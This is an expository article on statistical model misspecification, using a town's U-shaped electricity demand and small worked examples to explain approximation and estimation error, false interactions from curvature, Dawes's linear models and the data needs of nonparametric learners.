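# Model misspecification: how wrong functional forms cause prediction failure, and when flexible learners or built-in assumptions reduce it

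## Model assumptions and the parts of prediction error

A statistical model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fitting it means choosing the parameters that make it agree best with past data. The model is misspecified when no choice of parameters reproduces the true relation between its inputs and the outcome. Its predictions are then systematically wrong, and a larger sample does not correct them. Most economists, epidemiologists, engineers and builders of machine-learning systems accept the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong. The practical difficulty is telling how much of the error comes from the wrong form, because remedies for other kinds of error do not reduce it.

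Suppose a town's average daily electricity demand is 30 + (T − 20)²/10 megawatts, where T is the temperature in °C. Demand is lowest, at 30 megawatts, when the temperature is 20 °C, and rises to 70 megawatts at both 0 °C and 40 °C because residents run heaters on cold days and air conditioners on hot ones. Temperatures are spread evenly between 0 °C and 40 °C, and daily demand scatters around the curve with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. The best straight line for predicting demand is flat, at about 43 megawatts, which is 13 too high at 20 °C and 27 too low at 0 °C and 40 °C. A line fitted to 100 days of data has an average squared error of about 171 on new days. This average falls to about 167.6 with 1,000 days of data and 167.3 with 10,000, but no amount of data brings it below 167.2. A formula with a squared term would bring it close to 25.

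### The regression function and the model class

Squared error is the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. The prediction that minimizes it on average, for any combination of inputs, is the average outcome at those inputs. The regression function, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], gives this average for every x. In the town, it is the U-shaped curve. A model's functional form is the kind of formula it assumes, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, and its model class is the set of all prediction rules it can express as its parameters vary. A model is misspecified when its class does not contain the regression function, as when a model that can only express straight lines is used for the town's U-shaped curve.

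A form with several inputs can also fail by leaving out interactions. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, temperature and type of day interact if a hot afternoon adds more to demand on a working day, when offices run their cooling, than on a Sunday. An additive model sums a separate effect for each feature, so it cannot represent interactions, even if each effect is a complicated curve. A linear model is the simplest additive model, and it misses whatever part of the interaction a weighted sum of the features cannot reproduce.

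A parametric model has a fixed functional form and a fixed number of parameters. A straight line has two, whether the analyst has 100 days of data or 10,000. A nonparametric learner becomes more flexible as data accumulates. One example predicts tomorrow's demand by averaging demand on past days with similar temperatures, and narrows its definition of "similar" as the record grows. Such a learner can approach almost any regression function, though it may need a lot of data when there are many inputs.

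### Noise, approximation error and estimation error

The gap between the outcome and any prediction f(X) has two pieces, Y − m(X) and m(X) − f(X). Squaring their sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because outcomes scatter evenly around m at every input. What remains is

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²].

The first term on the right is noise, the variation that the available inputs cannot predict. The second term splits into approximation error and estimation error. Let g be the best rule in the model class. The approximation error, E[(m(X) − g(X))²], is the error of g beyond noise, and it persists however much data there is. The fitted rule usually does worse than g because the analyst has only a finite sample to find g from, and the extra error is the estimation error. For the town after 1,000 days, the parts are roughly as follows, in squared megawatts.

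| Fitted form | Noise | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25 | 142.2 | 0.4 | 167.6 |
| Quadratic | 25 | 0 | 0.1 | 25.1 |
| 15th-degree polynomial | 25 | 0 | 0.4 | 25.4 |

When the model class contains the regression function, estimation error here is close to the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by the number of days. The 15th-degree polynomial, with sixteen coefficients, therefore has about five times the estimation error of the quadratic, with three. The line has only two coefficients, but its estimation error is as large as the polynomial's. Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Assumption Lean Regression*. They split the distance between the outcome and the line into noise and a "nonlinearity", which is the distance between the line and the true curve. Both enter their formula for the sampling variance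 of the line's coefficients, so curvature that the line cannot follow disturbs the fit much as extra noise would.

More data shrinks the estimation error but not the other two parts. Better inputs or more careful measurement lower the noise, which can come from unobserved variables as well as from the instruments, as *Machine Learning Solutions for High Energy Physics* (2019) notes. Reducing approximation error requires a different class of functions. The class doesn't have to be larger, although people often assume it does. A larger class helps if it gets closer to the regression function, but it also increases estimation error. The formula a + b(T − 20)² has only two parameters, like the line, and has no approximation error. Someone who knows why demand rises at both ends can choose this formula and get a lower prediction error than with either polynomial.

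The error a learner adds while finding the best rule in a class is largely separate from the error of that rule itself. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) study probabilistic predictions when the true process may belong to a broader family than the learner's. They find that the learner's worst-case excess loss, relative to the best member of its own family, depends mainly on that family and hardly on how much broader the other one is. A misspecified model can therefore settle quickly and reliably on a rule that predicts poorly.

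### Bias, variance and optimisation error

Textbooks more often write the expected squared error as the sum of noise, bias and variance. If a model were fitted to each of many training sets of the same size, the fits could be averaged at every input. Bias is the mean squared gap between this average fit and the regression function, and variance is the mean squared scatter of the individual fits around their average. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents this decomposition as an identity that is not specific to linear models.

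The bias-variance trade-off is the further claim that bias falls and variance rises as models grow. This often holds, but not always. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) measured both in neural networks and found evidence that both can fall as a network gets wider. They also re-examined the 1992 experiments behind the older view and concluded that they did not support it.

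Bias is not in general the same as approximation error, nor variance the same as estimation error, although many authors treat them as such. Brown and Ali (2024) show this in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*. For a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares, the two decompositions coincide or nearly do; the qualification is needed because Berk and colleagues claim unbiased coefficients for a misspecified line only as the sample grows large. For other models the decompositions can differ, because the average of many fits need not belong to the model class. Brown and Ali's example is the stump, a rule that cuts the input at one threshold and predicts a constant on each side. Two stumps with thresholds at 1.6 and 2.1 average to a rule with three levels, which no single stump can express and which may be closer to the truth than the best stump. In their synthetic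 test with regression trees, bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six while approximation error stayed positive. Bias alone therefore doesn't show whether the functional form is correct. It can be zero when the form is wrong, as in this test, and a penalty that shrinks the coefficients creates bias even when the class contains the regression function.

So far we have assumed that the fitted rule is the one that fits the training data best. For a straight line, a formula gives that rule exactly. For a neural network or a tree, the algorithm searches step by step and may stop at a rule that fits less well. The resulting increase in prediction error is the optimisation error. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added it to the other two as a third part of the error beyond noise. More computing time or a better search reduces it.

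Their analysis also shows when optimisation error is worth tolerating. If examples are scarce and computing time is ample, it makes sense to optimise until this error is negligible. If time is the limit, a rough search leaves time to process more examples, which can reduce estimation error by more than the rough search adds in optimisation error. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters using one random example at a time, was among the worst optimisers they compared but among the best at predicting new data for a given amount of computing time. A flexible model may also predict badly because the algorithm failed to find the right rule within the model's class, and enlarging the class would not fix that.

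### Missing features and changed relations

Two other problems produce similar symptoms, and one is a missing feature. Suppose the town uses 8 megawatts less on weekends at any temperature. In a model whose only input is temperature, that difference becomes noise and makes up about 13 of the 25 units in the table. Adding the day of the week as an input removes those 13 units, but no curve in temperature alone can remove any of them, however flexible. The quadratic model is still correctly specified for its input, because it gives the right average demand at each temperature.

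Econometricians often list omitted variables among specification errors because they want to interpret coefficients. Berk and colleagues note that a feature's coefficient depends on which other features the model includes, and can even change sign. The concern is narrower for prediction, because the regression function is defined relative to the available inputs, and a coefficient that partly reflects a missing feature may still predict well.

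The other problem is that the relation itself can change. If half the town replaces gas boilers with electric heat pumps, electricity demand on cold days rises and the old curve is no longer correct. One winter of records from after the change would help correct it, even though ten more years of records from before the change would not.

A wrong functional form can be mistaken for such a change. An analyst in a cold town, where temperatures run from 0 to 20 °C, fits a line and finds that each extra degree lowers electricity demand by 2 megawatts. An analyst in a hot town, with temperatures from 20 to 40 °C, finds that each degree raises it by 2. Both towns may follow the same U-shaped curve. Berk and colleagues describe a similar case in which one curved relation between education and income holds for both men and women, but the two groups differ in how much education they have. Straight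 lines fitted to each group then have different slopes, and an analyst who adds an interaction between gender and education will wrongly conclude that education affects income differently for women. When the model is misspecified, different fitted slopes are weak evidence that the underlying relations differ, so an analyst should first compare the distributions of the inputs in the two groups.

### Inductive bias and the no-free-lunch theorem

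Many rules can fit a finite set of observations equally well, and inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some of them to others. (This differs from the bias in the bias-variance decomposition.) The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined it as any basis for such a choice "other than strict consistency with the instances", as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey. A restricted functional form is one kind of inductive bias. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, contrasts it with a soft preference that rules nothing out. An example is a 15th-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term, which stays close to a line unless the data support a curve.

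No inductive bias suits every problem, and the no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, giving eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. The pair has four possible answers. Any prediction is fully right under one of them, half right under two and fully wrong under one, so every learner's error rate averages one half. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved more generally that no learner beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible targets with equal weight and errors are counted only on inputs outside the training set. On this average, choosing the method that predicts held-out data worst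 does as well as choosing the one that predicts it best.

The result depends on the equal weighting, which amounts to assuming that the labels already seen give no information about the rest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified this assumption. The theorem does not prove that the targets met in practice satisfy it. Wolpert himself, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), rejects reading the theorem that way and writes that a learner's success depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no weighting: every procedure that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another procedure does well.

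The theorem also assumes that predictions are scored only as right or wrong. Wolpert acknowledged in a working paper that some learners have an a priori advantage under squared error. This advantage comes from predicting near the middle of the range and involves no learning. For example, if an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 1/12, while always predicting 0 gives 1/3.

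Whether real targets share enough structure for one learner to work well on many of them is partly an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested it by compression. Random labels can't be stored in much less space than a full list of them takes, but the researchers used trained networks to store the labels of most of their tabular datasets, and of two image collections, in far less. They argue that neural networks favour rules with short descriptions and that real problems tend to have such rules. Wolpert replies to arguments of this type that a preference for short descriptions is itself an assumption about the targets, and that showing the real world to be non-random does not by itself determine which learner to use. The compression results are good evidence against weighting all possible targets equally, but they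 don't settle which form suits a particular dataset. A straight line and a U-shaped curve both have short descriptions, and choosing between them takes data from both cold and hot weather, or some knowledge of heaters and air conditioners.

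## What a linear model learns when features interact

A linear model cannot represent an interaction, but as data accumulate, least squares still converges to the weighted sum of the features that is closest, on average, to the regression function. White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, treated fitted linear models as such approximations, and Buja, Berk and colleagues (2019) built on his results in *Models as Approximations I*. The accuracy lost by using a linear rule depends on how much of the interaction a weighted sum can approximate, which ranges from none to nearly all of it.

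### The best linear approximation

Write the features as a column X = (1, X₁, ..., Xₚ), where the leading 1 supplies the intercept, and a linear rule as βᵀX. The coefficients that minimize the average squared error over the whole population are

β = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[XY] = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[X m(X)].

The matrix E[XXᵀ] holds the average products of the features with one another, and E[XY] holds their average products with the outcome. The formula requires that these averages exist and that no feature is an exact weighted sum of the others, but m need not be linear. The two versions agree because noise averages to zero at every input, so the linear rule closest to the outcomes is also the one closest to the regression function. Ordinary least squares replaces the population averages with sample averages. These converge to the population averages as the sample grows, so the fitted coefficients converge to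 β.

The residual of the best linear rule, Y − βᵀX, is the sum of the noise and the nonlinearity from the previous section, m(X) − βᵀX, which includes missed interactions as well as missed curves. This residual is uncorrelated with every feature. If it were positively correlated with one, raising that feature's coefficient slightly would lower the average squared error, so β would not be the best choice. The noise is uncorrelated with any function of the features, so the nonlinearity must also be uncorrelated with every feature. Buja and colleagues stress that this follows from the definitions and assumes nothing about the data.

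Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relation. The nonlinearity is still an exact function of the features, so anyone who knew m could calculate it for every case. Berk and colleagues contrast the nonlinearity with the error term of a textbook linear model, which is independent of the features and so cannot be predicted from them.

In large samples the fitted coefficients scatter around β in a bell-shaped distribution with covariance

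(1/n) E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[δ²XXᵀ] E[XXᵀ]⁻¹,

where δ is the residual, with both its parts, and n is the number of cases. The factor 1/n makes the scatter shrink, and a confidence interval shrinks with it, but both stay centred on β. White's "sandwich" standard errors estimate this formula directly, and they remain valid when the regression function is not linear. The usual standard errors assume that the squared residual has the same average size everywhere. Buja and colleagues compared the two on counts of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. For the share of industrial buildings in a tract, the sandwich standard error was 1.8 times the usual one, and a coefficient that had looked clearly different from zero no longer did. A better standard error gives the interval its proper width, but it does not move the centre.

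### An example with two features

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent features that each take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, and let the regression function be x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. Both features have mean zero and variance one, and they are uncorrelated, so E[XXᵀ] is the identity matrix. Each coefficient is then the average of its feature times the outcome. For x₁ this is (4 − 2 + 2 − 0)/4 = 1. The coefficient of x₂ is also 1 and the intercept is 0, so the best linear rule is x₁ + x₂.

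| x₁ | x₂ | Regression function | Best linear rule | Nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | +2 |

The regression function has mean zero and variance (16 + 4 + 4 + 0)/4 = 6. The linear rule has variance 2, so it explains one third of the variance and leaves an approximation error of 4. The rule is off by 2 in every cell. It predicts too little when the features agree and too much when they differ, so the product x₁x₂ determines the sign of the error. Neither feature alone predicts that sign, because the errors average to zero at each value of x₁ and at each value of x₂. No additive model can do better, since every additive model of two-valued features is linear.

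If we add noise with variance 1 and fit the model to 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the average outcome when both features are +1 will be centred near 2 and extend about 0.76 to either side. With 10,000 cases, it will extend about 0.08. The true average is 4, so the larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

The coefficient of x₁ is 1, the average of two different effects. Each unit of x₁ adds 3 to the outcome when x₂ = +1 and subtracts 1 when x₂ = −1. More generally, as Serrano-Serrat (2026) notes in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, the coefficient averages the feature's slopes at each value of the other feature, weighted by how much the feature varies there. If x₁ hardly varied among cases with x₂ = −1, its coefficient would be close to 3. The best linear rule therefore depends on which inputs occur as well as on the regression function.

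Econometricians call the limits of such estimates pseudo-true parameters. They give the best linear predictions for new cases from the same population, because they minimize the expected prediction error in that population. But they can be a poor guide to action. When x₂ = −1, the linear model predicts that raising x₁ from −1 to +1 will produce a gain of 2, but the actual result is a loss of 2.

Buja and colleagues argue that a fitted slope still has a meaning when the model is wrong. They are replying to the statistician David Freedman, who saw little reason for practitioners to worry about how precisely they had estimated "the wrong parameter". After adjusting for the other features, the fitted slope is a weighted average of the slopes of the lines between every pair of cases, with more weight on pairs that lie further apart. This average can describe the overall direction of a relation,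 but Buja and colleagues concede that some relations have no overall direction, such as a U-shaped curve with inputs spread evenly around its lowest point. In the two-feature example, the average slope is 1, but no actual case has that slope.

In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) study when a rational decision-maker should act on pseudo-true values. In their setting, this makes sense only if the decision-maker believed beforehand that the misspecification was negligible, and small changes to that belief overturn the result. They propose intervals centred on the pseudo-true value, with a width that grows with the mismatch between the data and the best-fitting version of the model. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these would not shrink around the wrong value as the sample grew.

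An interaction can also have no effect on a linear model's coefficients. Bühlmann and van de Geer (2015), in *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models*, consider an outcome that includes the term 5·sin(πx₁x₂), where the features follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. Reversing the signs of both features leaves their product unchanged, so high and low values of x₁ come with the same outcomes on average. The best linear rule therefore gives both features a coefficient of zero, although the term can move the outcome by as much as 5 in either direction. Bühlmann and van de Geer prove that if the features are normally distributed and the best linear rule gives one a nonzero coefficient, the regression function does depend on that feature. An analyst who drops features because their linear coefficients are near zero may, however, discard the ones that interact.

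### When a linear rule loses little

Many interactions harm a linear model's predictions far less than this. We can compare two outcomes that depend on two independent features, each equally likely to be 1 (present) or 0 (absent). The first outcome is 1 only when both features are present, and the second is 1 only when exactly one is.

| Features present | "Both" | Best linear rule | "Exactly one" | Best linear rule |
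|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Variance explained | | two thirds | | none |

For "both", the linear rule is off by 0.25 in every cell. Its average squared error is 1/16 and the variance of the outcome is 3/16, so it explains two thirds of the variance. Predicting "both" whenever the rule exceeds 0.5 classifies every case correctly. For "exactly one", the best linear rule ignores the features and predicts 0.5, and no choice of weights and cutoff classifies every case correctly. Under any additive rule, the scores for "neither" and "both" add up to the same total as the scores for the two single-feature cells, so the rule cannot put both single-feature cells above a cutoff and the other two below it.

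The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that linear rules work well when each feature pushes the outcome in one direction, whatever the values of the other features. He called such relations conditionally monotone. An outcome that requires both features meets this condition in a weak form, since adding a feature never lowers the outcome. An outcome that requires exactly one feature violates it, because adding the second feature raises the outcome if the first is absent and lowers it if the first is present.

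His most striking case is a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, in which people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters set the value at ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stand for the three features, so the formula contained only interactions. Yet an equally weighted sum of the three features correlated 0.97 with the true values. People's estimates had an average correlation of 0.84, with the right answer shown after every trial.

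The 0.97 correlation can be derived by writing each feature as its mean μ plus a deviation, so that i = μ + u and j = μ + v. Then ij = μ² + μu + μv + uv, and a linear rule can fit every term except uv. If the three features are independent and share a mean μ and variance σ², the best linear rule explains 4μ²/(4μ² + σ²) of the variance. If each feature takes the whole numbers from 1 to 7 equally often, μ and σ² are both 4, so the rule explains 94% of the variance and the correlation is 0.97. Raising a feature always raises the outcome over this range. If the features ran from −3 to 3 instead, the mean would be zero and the rule would explain none of the variance, because whether raising a feature raised or lowered the outcome would depend on the values of the other two.

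The formula also implies that a linear rule loses less when the features vary little around their mean. Buja and colleagues make the same point about curves, noting that a linear model can look almost correctly specified over a narrow range of inputs. In the town from the previous section, the best line for temperatures from 0 °C to 40 °C has an approximation error of 142. For temperatures from 25 °C to 35 °C, the error is about 0.6, which is negligible compared with the noise of 25.

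Dawes attributed monotone relations to people's skill at choosing features and coding them so that more of each predicts more of the outcome. He thought people were bad at combining the features afterwards. His report *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* already described analysts as coding, or recoding, their predictors to make each relation monotone. The town's electricity demand is not monotone in temperature, but it rises with distance from 20 °C. Using that distance in place of temperature removes most of the misspecification before fitting a model.

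How the inputs are scaled can determine whether a linear model predicts better than the person whose judgments it models. Dawes recounts a study by Libby in which 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Libby built a linear model of each officer's judgments and found that 77% of the officers predicted better than their models. Goldberg then noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled them, 72% of the models predicted better than the officers.

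Dawes's larger claim was that the weights matter little once each has the right sign. In his data on 111 graduate students, an equally weighted sum of three standardized features correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for regression weights tested on students outside the fitting sample, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's ratings. He estimated that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature to beat equal ones. Using equal weights adds some approximation error but leaves almost no estimation error.

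This evidence does not show that interactions can be ignored. Dawes compared linear rules mainly with human judges and with one another, so his results do not show how a flexible learner would have done on the same data. He also measured success by correlation, which does not change if every prediction is doubled or shifted by a constant. He argued that most social choices only require picking the best candidates from a list. This is reasonable for admissions, but a grid operator needs to know the number of megawatts. A rule with a fair correlation can also rank cases wrongly. In the example with the ±1 features, the best linear rule has a correlation of 0.58 with the regression function, higher than the 0.48 for the graduate students, but it ranks the two mixed cells above the cell where both features are −1 when they should be below it.

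The monotone condition does not guarantee a good fit either. Suppose each of the two present-or-absent features occurs in only 10% of cases. A linear rule then explains just 18% of the variance of "both present", which meets Dawes's condition, but 78% of the variance of "exactly one present", which violates it. The sum of the two features matches "exactly one present" except when both occur, which now happens in only one case in a hundred. How much an interaction worsens a linear fit depends on how often the relevant combinations occur, which cannot be inferred from the direction of each effect.

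### Curvature that passes for an interaction

Adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature fixes the ±1 example, because the model class then contains the regression function. Product terms are less dependable when features take many values, though analysts often treat them as the general remedy. The term d·xz lets the effect of x change with z only at a constant rate, and it leaves everything else in the model linear. If the true relation is curved, the product term may absorb part of the curve.

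A post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, gives a simple example. Two features, x and z, have a correlation of 0.5, and the outcome y is x² plus noise, so z has no effect. An analyst who fits y = a + bx + cz + dxz still finds an interaction. The post attributes this to the omitted x² term. Because z tends to move with x, the product xz tends to move with x². If both features are normal with mean zero and variance one, and their correlation is ρ, the coefficient d converges to 2ρ/(1 + ρ²), which is 0.8 when ρ = 0.5.

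The false interaction improves the predictions. Adding the product to a linear model raises the share of the variance of x² it explains from zero to 40%. The other 60% is approximation error, which an x² term would have removed. A better fit after adding a product is therefore weak evidence that the features interact. A larger sample only makes the false interaction look more certain. Simonsohn's *Interacting With Curves* reports that the false-positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations.

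The sign of such an interaction can depend entirely on how the features are related. Simonsohn (2025), in *Dear Political Scientists*, imagines an admissions committee that rates PhD applicants by the logarithm of their score on the GRE, a standardized test, and never looks at their research experience. Applicants with more experience tend to have higher scores, and the logarithm flattens as scores rise. A regression with a product term therefore makes it look as if the committee gave the test less weight for experienced applicants. In a second group, where experience and scores are negatively correlated, the same regression makes it look as if the test got more weight for experienced applicants, even though the committee rated everyone by the same rule. Berk and colleagues' example of education and income has the same structure, with gender in place of research experience.

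Splitting the data does not solve the problem. Political scientists often use a "binning estimator", which divides the cases into those with low, medium and high values of z and fits a separate line in each group. In the admissions example, the estimated effect of a GRE point falls from 0.25 in the low-experience group to 0.18 in the high-experience group, which reproduces the false interaction. The Data Colada post also reports simulations with curved effects and no interaction, where the estimator's false-positive rate exceeded 70% in several scenarios.

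The three political scientists who proposed that estimator dispute the criticism, with two co-authors, in *A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (Hainmueller, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They argue that researchers want to know how the average effect of x differs between cases with different values of z, with x varying among those cases as it actually does. Simonsohn wants x held fixed in the comparison. When the outcome is x², the effect of a small increase in x is 2x. If the correlation between x and z is 0.5, cases with a given z have an average x of z/2, so the average effect among them is z. With x held fixed, the effect does not depend on z. The regression with a product term estimates the part that varies with z as 0.8z, which is wrong by either definition.

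Serrano-Serrat considers both questions legitimate. Someone planning for a general rise in extreme temperatures may want the average effect on poor and rich people at their present exposure, while someone who suspects that the rich are better sheltered needs to compare people with equal exposure. The two answers can differ only if effects are nonlinear and the features are dependent, and a linear interaction model can then miss both. Whether a model class contains the regression function concerns the second kind of comparison, which holds the other feature fixed, so a model for x² needs a curve but no interaction.

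The two sides agree more about the remedy than about the question. Hainmueller and colleagues accept that researchers under-model nonlinearity and recommend more flexible estimators, though they note that their own estimator needs a lot of data when x has a curved effect. Simonsohn recommends a generalized additive model, which estimates a curve for each feature from the data. Although the model is called additive, his version also includes a joint term for the two features, so it can represent an interaction once the separate curves have accounted for the curvature. Hainmueller and colleagues object that, with many features, his approach still requires the researcher to know where the nonlinearities are.

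Beiser-McGrath and Beiser-McGrath (2022), in *The consequences of model misspecification for the estimation of nonlinear interaction effects*, show that a curved effect of a control variable can make a linear interaction look nonlinear if the control is correlated with one of the interacting features. The diagnostic tools recommended in the literature did not reveal this problem. The paper's remedy is to include many curved and product terms in the model and use the adaptive lasso, a penalized regression, to discard those that the data do not support.

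Checking correlations does not rule out the problem either. Matuschek extends the analysis to features that are dependent but not necessarily correlated. For example, if x is spread symmetrically around zero and z equals x², the two are uncorrelated, but their product is x³, so a cubic effect of x alone would be indistinguishable from an interaction between x and z.

A cautious analyst would therefore add a curve for every feature along with the products. With twenty features, that means 20 squares, 190 pairwise products and 1,140 three-way products, and every coefficient adds to the estimation error.

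## How much data flexible learners need

An analyst who does not know which curves and products to include in a formula can instead predict from past cases that resemble the new one. With enough data, this removes the approximation error, but it takes more data than a correct formula would, and the extra amount grows steeply with the number of inputs.

### Predicting from nearby cases

The simplest such method is k-nearest-neighbours regression. To predict the town's electricity demand at 20 °C, it finds the k past days with temperatures closest to 20 °C and averages their demand. If the record has 1,000 days spread evenly from 0 °C to 40 °C, the nearest 50 are within 1 °C of 20 °C.

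The average has two sources of error. First, the curve bends, so typical demand on the neighbouring days differs from typical demand at the target. Away from the ends of the range, a window reaching h degrees to each side makes the average h²/30 megawatts too high. Second, the noise cancels only partly, leaving a variance of 25/k.

| Neighbours | Window | Squared error from the bend | Squared error from noise | Total |
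|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.2 °C | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 50 | ±1 °C | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 130 | ±2.6 °C | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 500 | ±10 °C | 11.11 | 0.05 | 11.16 |

If the window's width stays fixed as data accumulate, the error from the bend (approximation error) remains, while the error from noise (estimation error) shrinks toward zero. Narrowing the window as the record grows reduces both. With 10,000 days, the best window is about ±1.6 °C, which holds about 810 days and lowers the total error to 0.04. Ten times as much data has therefore divided the error by about 6, whereas it would have divided the quadratic formula's error by 10.

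*Nonparametric Regression* (Tibshirani and Wasserman, 2019) shows that the error of nearest-neighbour regression, beyond noise, goes to zero for any regression function if the outcome has a finite variance and the number of neighbours, k, grows at the right rate. As the sample size n increases, k must grow without limit while becoming a vanishing share of the data, as it does if k is the square root of n.

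Kernel smoothing replaces the sharp cutoff with weights that usually fall with distance from the target, at a rate set by a number called the bandwidth. The resulting curve is smoother, but local averages, weighted or not, do badly at the edges of the data. At 0 °C every neighbour is warmer, so the average over the nearest 130 days is about 9.5 megawatts too low. Local linear regression fits a line to the neighbours instead of averaging them, and would miss by less than 0.5 megawatts here.

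A smoothing spline uses all the data at once. It is the curve m that minimizes

Σ(Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ))² + λ∫m″(x)² dx.

The first term measures how far the curve is from the observations, and the second measures how much it bends. The solution consists of cubic pieces joined at the data points. If λ is close to zero, the curve passes through every observation (when no two share an input), and if λ is very large, it becomes a straight line. The penalty λ therefore controls how smooth the curve is, as the width of a window does.

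For a given window or penalty, all these methods predict with a weighted sum of past outcomes. The effective degrees of freedom measure their flexibility, and are the sum of the weights that each observation has in its own prediction. This sum equals the number of coefficients for least squares and n/k for nearest neighbours, where n is the number of observations and k is the number of neighbours averaged. Averaging the nearest 130 of 1,000 days is therefore about as flexible as fitting a formula with eight coefficients.

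### Stone's rate and the curse of dimensionality

With several inputs, a useful neighbour has to be similar in all of them. If a neighbourhood reaches a distance h in each of d directions, the share of the data inside it is proportional to hᵈ, and the error from noise is proportional to 1/(nhᵈ). For a regression function with s derivatives, a suitable local method has a squared error from bending proportional to h²ˢ. The two errors balance when h is proportional to n^(−1/(2s+d)), and the total then falls as

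n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

*Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (Stone, 1982) proved that no method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions with s derivatives. The paper states the result for the unsquared error, whose exponent is half as large. Halving the squared error takes 2^((2s+d)/(2s)) times as much data, and the table gives examples for functions with two derivatives.

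| Inputs | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | 18 times |
| 2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 10 | 11 times | 3,200 times |
| 20 | 64 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Any number, correct parametric model | 2 times | 10 times |

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Pleiss (2025), in *Lecture 11*, illustrates it with points spread evenly through a ball. The 10% of points nearest the centre lie within 32% of the radius in two dimensions, 79% in ten and 98% in a hundred. With many inputs, the nearest cases are hardly nearer than the rest. Bhattacharya, Fan and Mukherjee (2023) note in *Deep Neural Networks for Nonparametric Interaction Models with Diverging Dimension* that no method can guarantee that the error goes to zero if the number of inputs grows faster than the natural logarithm of the sample size, which is only about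 14 for a million cases.

Smoother functions take less data to learn. With 20 inputs, halving the error takes 64 times the data if the function has two derivatives, but 4 times if it has ten. However, analysts rarely know how smooth the function is, and *Nonparametric regression based on hierarchical interaction models* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2015) points out that without some smoothness assumption, there is no guaranteed rate at which the error falls as data grows. The guarantee that nearest neighbours eventually succeed for any regression function therefore doesn't indicate how much data they need.

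Stone's rate describes the hardest functions in a class, and real problems can be much easier. Pleiss reports that nearest neighbours correctly classify 97.3% of a standard set of handwritten digits, using 784 inputs and 60,000 training images. This is probably because images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and such structure improves the rate. The rate also describes only how fast error falls as data are added, so a nearly flat function of 20 inputs may be easy to predict even with little data.

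### When a richer model overtakes a simpler one

A misspecified model can still be the better choice for a given amount of data. Suppose a simple model has p₁ parameters and approximation error A, while a richer model has p₂ parameters and contains the regression function. Let σ² be the noise variance. If the noise has the same variance everywhere, a least-squares fit with p parameters has an estimation error of about pσ²/n. The expected errors beyond noise are then

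simple: A + p₁σ²/n  richer: p₂σ²/n.

Setting them equal gives the sample size at which the richer model overtakes:

n* = σ²(p₂ − p₁)/A.

Each extra parameter thus requires another σ²/A observations before the richer model overtakes the simpler one. If the richer model is also misspecified, A is the simpler model's approximation error minus the richer model's, and if that difference is zero or negative, the richer model never overtakes.

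A linear model with ten binary features has 11 parameters. The most flexible alternative is a table with a separate average for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of features, which can represent every possible interaction. If the noise variance is 1 and the linear model's approximation error is 0.1, the table becomes more accurate than the linear model after 1 × (1,024 − 11)/0.1 = 10,130 observations, or about ten per combination. With 2,000 observations, the table's error beyond noise is about five times the linear model's, even though only the linear model is misspecified.

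The formula slightly underestimates the table's error. Even if all combinations are equally likely, some cells receive fewer than ten observations by chance, which makes their averages noisier. Correcting for this moves the crossing to about 11,300. If some combinations are rare, the table may need much more data to predict them well.

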